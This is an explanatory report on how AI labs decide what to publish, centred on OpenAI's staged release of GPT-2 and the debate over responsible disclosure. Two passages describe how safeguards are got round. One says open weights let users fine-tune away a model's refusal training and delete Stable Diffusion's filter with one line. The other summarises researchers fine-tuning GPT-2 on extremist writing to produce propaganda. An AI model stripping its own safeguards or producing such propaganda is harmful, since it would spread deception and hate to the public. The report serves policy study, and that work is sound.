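# How AI labs decide what to publish and release: from forecasts of misuse to tests of present capability

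## What an AI lab can publish, release or hold back

An AI lab is a company, or sometimes a university group or non-profit, that builds artificial intelligence models. When a lab finishes a model, it has to decide how much to tell outsiders about it and whether to let them use it. Researchers call their shared expectations about these decisions "publication norms". Until 2019, the norm in machine learning was to put nearly everything online. In February of that year, the American lab OpenAI departed from this norm by withholding a language model, GPT-2, because its staff could imagine ways people might misuse it. Since then, the leading labs have relied more on tests of what a finished model can do.

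### Models, training and weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into it. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. The connections between units vary in strength, and the numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights.

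Training is the process that sets the weights. The network gets a passage of text and guesses the next word, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. GPT-2's training consisted only of this exercise, repeated over 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, explains that a model first gets better at the exercise by picking up syntax, but to improve further it must pick up something about how the world works. Developers today add a second stage, post-training, in which they reward the answers they want and teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

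The first stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Running the finished model costs far less. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) estimates that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and that it costs between 0.2 and 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt. The model's weights take up about 129 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who copies that file gets the result of the whole training run for almost nothing, which is why so much of the argument about release concerns the weights.

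### The parts of a publication

Releasing a model can mean sharing several different things, and a lab can share or withhold each one separately.

| What the lab shares | What it lets another person do |
|---|---|
| An announcement | Learn that the result is possible and roughly how good it is |
| A paper | Understand the method and, with enough skill, data and computing power, try to rebuild the model |
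| The training data | Look for bias or private material in it, or train another model on it |
| The training code | Repeat the training, given the data and the computers |
| The weights | Run the model in private, alter it by further training, and pass on copies |
| Access to a hosted copy | Send requests to a model on the developer's computers, on the developer's terms |

In this report, "release" means making a model available to others, either by giving them its weights or by letting them use a copy that the developer runs (the last two rows of the table).

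*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a scale of how much a lab can share, from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program in half-ordinary language), to source code with a trained model and tutorials. The less a lab shares, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to get the same capability. A lab can also publish its code but leave out the hyperparameters, the training settings that take a lot of expensive trial and error to find. Some of the knowledge needed is never written down, because it consists of tricks that only the people who trained the model know.

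To run a model from its weights, a user also needs a description of the network's structure and some code, but a competent programmer can write that code without the developer's help. The developer then can't control how people use the model or recall copies of the weights. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, and can undo its training to refuse requests. Filters added outside the model are even easier to remove. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* reports that users could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code.

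Many companies describe a model as "open source" when they have published only the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects that nobody can reproduce such a model from scratch without the training code and data. "Open-weight model" is the more exact name for a model whose weights anyone can download. Some releases are fully open. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of models from a Swiss project, the weights, the training and evaluation code, and every training dataset are public. A download is useful only to people who can run the model, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a component is available and whether people have the computers and skills to use it.

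*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) divides the parts of an AI system into the model itself, components for analysing its risks and components for replicating it, but notes that these groups overlap. Outside researchers, for example, want the original training data to find out what the model has learned, while rivals want it to build the same model. A lab that withholds the data from rivals therefore also withholds it from researchers, unless it arranges private access for them.

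Hosting the model avoids part of this difficulty. Users reach it through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can monitor and limit traffic, fix faults for everyone at once, and cut off abusers. Such controlled access is imperfect, because a determined customer can collect the model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them.

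### Why machine learning was open

Before 2019, few researchers worried much about choosing among these options. Shevlane, who interviewed members of the field between 2019 and 2021, describes a system centred on conferences. Researchers submitted short papers, usually about eight pages long, and other researchers reviewed them for scientific merit. Authors usually also put the paper online with a link to their code. Colleagues expected them to upload the weights if repeating the training would take weeks or cost thousands of dollars, and to upload any new dataset they had built.

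Releasing code and weights with a paper was largely ordinary scientific practice. Training code records how a model was made, much as a biologist's lab notebook records an experiment. The weights give other researchers the model itself, which is more complete than any written description of it. If a paper reports that a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, a sceptic with the weights can check the result.

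Openness also let people build on each other's work. Most papers in the field make one change to a known technique and measure the effect, so progress depends on each group being able to continue from where the last one stopped. Nobody owned the ideas in a published paper, and authors could ask only for a citation. This suited them, because citations and conference papers got people hired and promoted.

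Another argument for open release was that it let more people take part in AI development. Free software had a long tradition of sharing code to lower costs and reduce the power of large companies, and many AI researchers personally valued that tradition. This argument has grown stronger as training has become more expensive. A university or small firm that could never pay to train a leading model can download one and adapt it, for instance to a language that the big companies neglect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a main benefit of open weights, especially for poorer regions, and suggests that it may outweigh the added risk where a model is too weak to be dangerous.

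The norm had exceptions. Google and Facebook trained models on in-house datasets that they never shared. Brundage and colleagues observed that when researchers held results back, they usually did so for reasons of intellectual property, such as the fear that a competitor would publish first. They hardly ever did so because of danger to the public. Reviewers checked whether a model performed as well as claimed and whether the paper cited the right work, but the process didn't require anyone to consider what others might do with the model. Shevlane wrote that AI systems travelled the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", treated as scientific objects rather than as machines.

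### Dual use, and two warnings in 2018

Other sciences had to decide what to publish before AI labs did, because some of their work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both good and harmful ends. The standard example in biology is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat better. The results may help people prepare for an epidemic or start one. In computer security, the standard example is a program that searches software for flaws, which defenders can use to fix them and attackers can use to break in. Security researchers customarily practice responsible disclosure, which means telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling the public.

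In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues published a report applying this thinking to AI, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) describes it as a 100-page report by 26 authors from 14 institutions. It covered attacks that were already possible or seemed plausible within five years, from automated hacking to drones and propaganda. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is, so researchers may not be able to avoid harmful applications simply by choosing harmless projects.

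On publication they were tentative. They put forward four alternatives to full openness for further study:

- assessing the risks of a piece of research before publishing it
- offering a capability through a central service, without the underlying code
- sharing sensitive results only within a trusted group
- borrowing rules from other dual-use fields

They also warned that labs might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. One question they left open was whether anyone can tell in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities lend themselves to abuse. Labs have faced that question in nearly everything they have tried since.

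Three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, which publicised it in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* and urged the field to acknowledge that its technology was dual-use. In the same year OpenAI adopted a Charter, a short statement of its principles. OpenAI wrote there that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. This was a forecast of OpenAI's own conduct, and it did not specify which concerns would justify publishing less or what evidence they would require. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, has no sentence on publishing research.

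### Anticipated harm, present capability and observed misuse

A lab might ask whether it has a good reason to hold back a model that writes phishing emails. Phishing is fraud in which the attacker sends a message posing as someone trustworthy to get a password or a payment. In spear phishing, the attacker first studies the victim and tailors the message, which works better but takes skilled labour.

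An *anticipated harm* is one that someone predicts and nobody has yet observed. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would do the work of spear phishing, letting attackers send tailored messages in bulk, perhaps in languages they did not speak. They also imagined chatbots that might eventually pass for another person on a video call. They reasoned from costs and from where the technology was heading, so their predictions did not depend on any particular model existing.

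A *present capability* is something a particular finished model can be shown to do in a test. By 2018, researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built an automated system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many recipients clicked on the link, which could have been malicious. This demonstrated the capability, but the researchers were trying to improve security, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

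*Observed misuse* is a documented case of someone using a model to do harm. Such evidence came later. For example, Google reported that in late 2025 government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using language models for tasks that included producing phishing lures quickly.

The prediction, the ability and the crime can each occur without the others, so they are not a fixed sequence of stages. In 2018 the impostor on the video call was only a prediction, with no working model and no victim. A model may be able to write an excellent phishing email although nobody predicted it, since developers who train a general text predictor do not choose its skills one by one, and have often discovered some of them only after release. If a gang uses a weak model to correct the spelling in phishing emails its members wrote, that is misuse, even though the model would fail any test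 of whether it can deceive a careful reader and perhaps no forecaster had considered such a mundane use.

A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that there is none, because an investigator who finds a phishing email often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Reports of rising crime, on the other hand, can lead people to overestimate misuse. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress counted 1,380% more attacks of one phishing type in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Criminals were automating whole attacks by then, but the count alone does not show how much of the rise was due to language models. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) comes closer to showing the models' effect. It reports a 450% increase in the rate at which people click, which reflects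 how well the messages work and not just how many there are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is strong evidence of criminals and states using AI in their cyber operations, but that its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks remains uncertain.

The evidence also arrives at different times. Anyone can forecast misuse before training begins, but testing requires a model. Misuse by outsiders mostly shows up after release, and if the lab released downloadable weights, it can no longer withdraw them in response.

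## GPT-2 in 2019: a model withheld because of misuse its makers imagined

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a scaled-up version of its 2018 model GPT. The largest of GPT-2's four sizes had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as GPT, and OpenAI had trained it on more than ten times as much text. The text came from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to.

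### What GPT-2 could do

A user typed the opening of a text and GPT-2 continued it in the same style. OpenAI's best-known example began with two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news report and introduced an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. Shevlane takes this as a sign that the model had learned more than syntax, because the name and employer both suit a scientist working in the Andes.

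OpenAI had chosen its samples by hand, and a good one usually took a few attempts. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, OpenAI judged about half the attempts reasonable, but on technical subjects the results could be poor. The model also repeated itself, changed topic without warning, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

The size of the advance depended on the test. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.5, and one researcher joked on Twitter that a gain of 0.8 had apparently made it dangerous. On LAMBADA, which requires reading a long passage to guess a missing word, the record fell from 99 to 8.6, compared with human scores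 of between 1 and 2.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Stanford student Eric Zelikman based his defense of OpenAI largely on the LAMBADA benchmark. LAMBADA seems the better guide, since OpenAI was worried about long, coherent passages. Zelikman conceded that GPT-2's method was close to what others had already published, and that most of the gain came from more data and computing power.

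### The decision in February

In the announcement OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could imagine:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing

Nobody had yet used GPT-2 to cause any of these anticipated harms. OpenAI's evidence was a set of samples that its own staff had read and a guess about what other people would do with text of that quality.

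A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron described how the worry grew inside the lab. During 2018 staff tried out the unfinished model and began comparing it to deepfakes, the realistic fake videos then in the news. Cameron remembered people asking OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport and posted the results to colleagues, taking care not to pick only the good ones. The samples alarmed colleagues more than the earlier discussion had.

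OpenAI released the smallest model, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security that not everyone thought it was justified in using. OpenAI wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

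OpenAI withheld the model partly for fear of misuse, but Cameron told Shevlane that the decision was also "a symbolic thing". Staff expected much more powerful models within a few years and thought labs would not be ready to handle them unless they began changing their habits while the stakes were low. They were also in a hurry because of a post that Google researchers had published in January 2019, which listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications of a related system. People at OpenAI read it and concluded that Google would soon release something similar in the usual way, and that they had to go first if they wanted to frame the discussion.

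OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce its results. By withholding the model, it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field some time for discussion.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

According to a commentary from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

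People suspected hype for several reasons. OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit structure in 2019 and raising capital, so onlookers could see how it would gain from appearing to have a frighteningly good model. Journalists had also been able to try GPT-2 before other scientists could. Shevlane adds an explanation less specific to OpenAI. Progress in the field comes in small steps and careers depend on credit, so a lab that calls its model new and dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough. University researchers already thought company labs got too much credit for well-marketed papers, and many heard the warning as more marketing.

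Critics also objected that withholding the model damaged open science, because other groups could not check OpenAI's results or build on the larger models. EFF, an American digital-rights group, pointed out that Google had published its own language model, BERT, in full less than half a year earlier, and that a wave of further research had followed. It argued that a unilateral break by a respected lab endangered the field's open norms, and urged OpenAI to give academics the full model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the article Zelikman was answering, accepted the concern about misuse but argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that GPT-2 was not one of them. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching group fast.ai, objected that OpenAI's case rested on abuse "at scale",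 but neither the paper nor the announcement seemed to specify the scale.

Some researchers sided with OpenAI. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, asked whether the field should wait until someone used its research to cause harm before deciding how to handle such research. Zelikman thought it was useful to have this debate about a model with limited consequences, before a more dangerous one arrived.

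Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research. He said there were none yet, so OpenAI was producing one. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, said he was sad about the tinkerers who could have built things with the full model, but he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far.

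Shevlane's interviews suggest that the critics were partly right, and that OpenAI did want people to notice. But staff would have written much the same announcement whether they wanted attention for publication norms or for their company, so the text doesn't show which they wanted. Cameron, at least, claimed to have expected a hostile reception from the start. Their motive also doesn't affect whether the model was dangerous, which OpenAI and its partners spent the rest of the year trying to find out.

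### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI called its approach "staged release" and described it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. Larger models generally write more coherent text, so the lab releases a smaller, weaker one first. It watches what people do with that model, gives outsiders time to study it, and uses what it learns to decide about the next size up.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the newly released model | Released alongside it |
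|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first reported as 117 million) | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) | Samples from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million (first reported as 762 million) | A report on the first six months, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | A stronger detector and a fuller report |

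OpenAI could stop at each step, though it could not take back what it had already released. When it published the 774-million-parameter model, it said it planned to release the last model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the one it had just published could change the plan.

OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models before releasing them to the public. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied extremists' use of the models. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon on bias. Under the standard terms, partners could use the model only for an agreed project, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

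Most researchers therefore had the same access as everybody else. Shevlane thinks this weakened the scheme, because some researchers who couldn't study GPT-2 built their own version.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch ran two rounds of experiments on whether readers found GPT-2's news articles credible. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article from its first one or two paragraphs, and a person picked the three or four most readable of 20 attempts. Readers found the chosen samples from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the rate was around 75%, statistically similar to the rate for the real article. In one group that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of readers judged the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for genuine ones. OpenAI wrote that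 such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, in the same post that released the 774-million-parameter model.

Picking the best samples by hand hides how bad the rest are, which matters if the fear is of text produced in bulk. So in the second round, which Kreps and McCain described in October, no one hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

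The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

Readers' comments help explain why such faulty text scored so highly. One person rejected a story because it had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars, but many others noticed errors or missing sources and still found the story plausible enough to believe. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. Kreps and McCain gave no score for a human-written article in this round, so the results can be used to compare the models with each other but not with a journalist. They also surveyed readers about one model at a time, starting with the smallest, so differences between the groups of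 readers may have affected the scores.

### Propaganda, and the problem of detecting it

The Middlebury team, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, acted as an extremist with some technical skill might. They collected writings from four ideologies and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They used manifestos by mass shooters for white supremacy; speeches by the leader of Islamic State for jihadism; a magazine and a book for anarchism; and works by Lenin, Mao and others for Marxism-Leninism. They then generated about 50 texts from each copy, starting from the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and feeding the last sentence of each output back in to get a longer piece.

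They had no good way to score ideology directly, so they looked at each model's most distinctive words and checked whether a sorting algorithm could separate the texts by topic, which it mostly could. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and their arguments were fairly consistent, with some lapses. One white-supremacist text attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos quotes such arguments to refute them. The experiment showed that fine-tuning for propaganda was feasible, but the team had only planned a survey to test whether people could tell the results from real extremist writing.

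This would matter less if platforms could reliably spot machine-written text. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from human-written web pages, and it was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model. On a site with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right on 95% of each kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, which would cut the false alarms on this site to fewer than a thousand.

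*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the nine months, reports that detection accuracy passes 90% only once a text is about 70 words long, and many social media posts are shorter than that. An earlier, simpler detector scored 88% on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, where guessing would score 50%, so detection was getting harder as the models grew. Fine-tuning made it harder still. A detector from another lab missed nearly all of the Middlebury team's extremist texts.

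They did find one use for the detector, which almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. If it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, an analyst would have good reason to suspect that some of the accounts were using a language model.

### Watching for misuse

OpenAI also looked for people who were planning to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues divided them into three tiers by skill and resources:

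- people with little skill and few resources, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious
- people who can program moderately well and are willing to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool
- "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state

For evidence on the first two tiers, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had written code or instructions to carry them out. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and by mid-May they were discussing misuse less. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of OpenAI's February announcement, which had warned of misuse,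 had prompted the discussion.

OpenAI could learn almost nothing about the third tier from forums, because a state's propaganda department has no reason to discuss its plans on a public message board. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that groups in this tier were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, that OpenAI could not spend significant resources on tracking them, and that several governments had already experimented with the model.

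### Copies and rivals

Other groups replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was studying its models, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained on news articles. Given a headline and a web address, GROVER would write a story to fit. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team held back the largest version at first, as OpenAI had done, but released the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, argued that the best detector of a model's text is a version of the model itself, so defenders need the weights. OpenAI had offered Zellers' group only a restricted demonstration of a smaller GPT-2, which was not enough for their research.

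The next challenge came on 6 June, when Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) explains that the work took about 200 hours and cost Leahy only 600 to 800 euros, because Google provided free computing power, which Leahy valued at around $43,000. Leahy promised to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

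OpenAI arranged a call almost immediately. Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 explained the dangers they had in mind, and Leahy came away better informed but still inclined to release the model. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris did not think releasing this model would do much direct harm, but argued that someone would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague had safety concerns. On 13 June, Leahy announced that the model would stay private.

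Leahy turned out to have given up little by withholding the copy. With OpenAI's help Leahy tested it properly, and Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, far worse than the original's 8.6. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. In the discussion under *the hacker learns to trust* (2019), a LessWrong post about the affair, one commenter called the decision to withhold it purely symbolic. The case is better evidence on whether researchers can talk each other out of a release than on whether an undergraduate could match OpenAI.

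Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. In August they published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that fell between OpenAI's two largest on most tests. *OpenGPT-2* reported that neither student had worked on language modelling before, that they had adapted GROVER's code, and that a training run cost about $50,000 in computing time, which Google again provided. They reasoned that if they could do it, many others could too, and that keeping the weights secret would mainly delay research on defences. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users steer the text towards a chosen style, such as posts on a conspiracy-theory forum. This removed one reason for thinking that such models would be hard to misuse.

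Google's generosity was partly commercial, as Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its own chips. The cost of training was also bound to fall. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who by January 2026 could train a better model than GPT-2 in about three hours for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. When the price of training is what keeps others from reproducing a model, they become able to afford it at something like that rate.

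Still, more developers withheld their models than OpenAI's critics had predicted. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 kept their larger models private until OpenAI released its own, though AI21 publicly doubted that the danger was serious. The chip-maker NVIDIA published the code for a model of 8.3 billion parameters but not the weights. Shevlane estimates that without staged release, a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2 four to seven months earlier.

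### The decision in November

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019. In February it had reasoned from what an attacker might do, but by November it could cite measurements. In particular, it wrote that the small gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter model, as scored by Cornell, made it more inclined to release the full model.

Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model by then, so withholding the largest model could prevent only the harms that required it. Later writers call this added danger the marginal risk of a release. Each of the last two steps in the series roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the gain in score shrank. The step from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, while the step from 774 to 1,558 million raised it by only 0.19, from 6.72 to 6.91, so a propagandist who already had the smaller model would gain little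 from the larger one.

This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 200 readers per model, a real gap may not be statistically significant, and Kreps and McCain presumed that this one would become significant with more readers. They also found that the largest model's advantage came mainly from its best stories. Nineteen readers gave it a perfect score, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. A difference of five readers out of 200 could easily be chance, but an attacker who picks the best of many attempts cares about the top of the range, which can't be seen in an average.

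Kreps and McCain reported the larger jump, of 0.65, in October, two months after OpenAI had released the model that produced it. The first round of results had already suggested the same thing in August, but OpenAI released the model anyway. By November that 774-million-parameter model had become the baseline, which is partly why its successor looked harmless.

Some findings counted against release. Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI conceded that its detector was not accurate enough to work alone. OpenAI weighed these findings against the lack of strong evidence of misuse and the useful applications that had appeared, such as tools for completing code and correcting grammar.

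Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did. With the Brown students' model and CTRL already online, OpenAI would have had little to protect even if Cornell's score had been much worse. It is hard to know how much OpenAI relied on the measurements to decide and how much it used them to justify a release that had become nearly unavoidable.

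The partner studies covered only part of what OpenAI had feared in February. Kreps and McCain tested fake news, using only one foreign-policy story. None of the studies tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate a particular person or write a phishing email that worked. For spam, phishing and abusive posts, OpenAI relied mostly on monitoring forums, where a lack of discussion could mean that nobody was interested or that interested people were elsewhere. OpenAI also still had to forecast misuse. Solaiman and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build an easy public tool for producing synthetic text in bulk. They called this a substantial threat but could not predict when it would come.

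States remained the largest gap in staged release, which Solaiman and colleagues believed mainly affected people of low and middling skill. Zelikman had made the same objection in February while defending OpenAI, arguing that the governments and large corporations that could get the most out of a model like GPT-2 could also afford to build their own.

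## Responsible disclosure, and whether publication helps attackers or defenders

OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and many of its critics also drew on that field. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, who told them that security researchers often keep a software flaw secret for only about a month. OpenAI was holding back its model for much longer. The comparison supports either side only if a text generator is enough like a software flaw.

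### How responsible disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that lets a malicious site read people's saved passwords. The steps are roughly these:

1. The researcher privately tells the company that makes the browser, because only the company can change the program for everyone.
2. The researcher and the company agree on a deadline, or the researcher sets one.
3. The company confirms the flaw, writes a patch (a change to the code that removes it) and sends the patch to users.
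4. The researcher publishes the details, so that users know to update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

The deadline matters because a company may prefer to leave a flaw unfixed while the public doesn't know about it. Repairs cost money, and admitting a flaw is embarrassing. Meanwhile, a criminal may find the same flaw. A fixed publication date gives the company a reason to hurry and keeps the researcher from staying silent indefinitely.

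### The EFF objection

In February 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, argued that none of this applied to GPT-2. Its objection had three premises:

- **There is no vendor to notify.** The browser's maker can repair the browser, but nobody makes or maintains the public's readiness to believe fluent text. EFF called the risk "societal" and said that society as a whole had to be informed.
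- **There is no repair to wait for.** EFF argued that no finite period of secrecy would lessen the risks. They would grow instead, as powerful institutions reproduced the model while public understanding lagged behind.
- **There is no planned date of disclosure.** In computer security the goal is always for the knowledge to become public within a reasonable time, and OpenAI had given no date or plan for releasing the full model.

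EFF concluded that OpenAI was misusing the term "responsible disclosure" to justify withholding research. It also thought the announcement itself was risky, because OpenAI had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment. As a result, the public got headlines about a robot apocalypse, and nobody outside the company could tell how good the model was.

EFF was right that OpenAI's announcement lacked a date, but OpenAI corrected that fault by releasing the full model in November. The other two premises are about the technology, so no release schedule could change them.

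The best reply is that a delay gives society time to prepare. Platforms can build detectors, newspapers can tighten their checks, and researchers can find out which uses are dangerous. EFF partly accepted this, since it wanted society to develop ways to detect machine-written text or manage its effects. Such work takes months, and attackers can use the model in the meantime if the lab publishes it immediately.

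The studies and detectors of 2019 only partly support this reply, because OpenAI's delay also held up some of the people trying to prepare, such as Rowan Zellers' group. Preparation also has no clear end. Someone who finds a browser flaw can wait to publish until it is patched, but nobody can say when the public has become hard enough to fool.

A lab can defend a delay even when there is no vendor to fix the problem, but it has to say who will use the time, how they will use it and what access they need. OpenAI did some of this when it recruited four research partners. EFF's claim that no period of secrecy could lessen the risks goes too far, because a delay also keeps the model away from people who could not build their own.

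### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to replace the analogy with a list of questions. Scholars of international relations use "offense-defense balance" to mean how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and had applied it to weapons such as the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe applied it to knowledge, asking whether publishing a particular piece of it would give more help to people who want to cause a harm or to those who want to prevent it. They left out every other benefit of publishing, such as economic growth and faster science, so a paper could do badly on their test and still be worth publishing.

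How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might discover it independently or learn it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every lab reasoned this way, none would hold anything back. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule for a profession, but it is less help to a lab acting alone, which may give up the benefits of publishing and still not prevent another group from releasing the same work.

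Whether publication helps attackers also depends on whether they can use what they read. Some would never read a research paper, or could not understand one. A publication may contain everything an attacker needs, or the attacker may still need money, equipment and skill. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of an AI publication. An original idea helps experts who had almost reached it. Code helps weaker programmers, because experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

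Publication helps defenders only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. A publication that only warns of a danger adds nothing if everyone has already noticed it. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. There may be no good solution if the weakness is part of how a system works, or if the attack can overwhelm any defence. The larger the possible harm, the more good or damage publication can do.

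These questions give quite different answers for a software flaw and for a text generator like GPT-2.

| Question | Flaw in widely used software | Generator of fake text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because there is a constant supply of flaws and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery | States might build their own model, but many spammers and small groups could not |
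| Can attackers use what the finder publishes? | Easily, if it includes ready-made attack code | Easily, if it includes the weights; a paper alone demands skill and money |
| Does the warning tell defenders anything new? | Yes, because they seldom know which hidden flaw to look for | Not much, because fake text is an obvious misuse |
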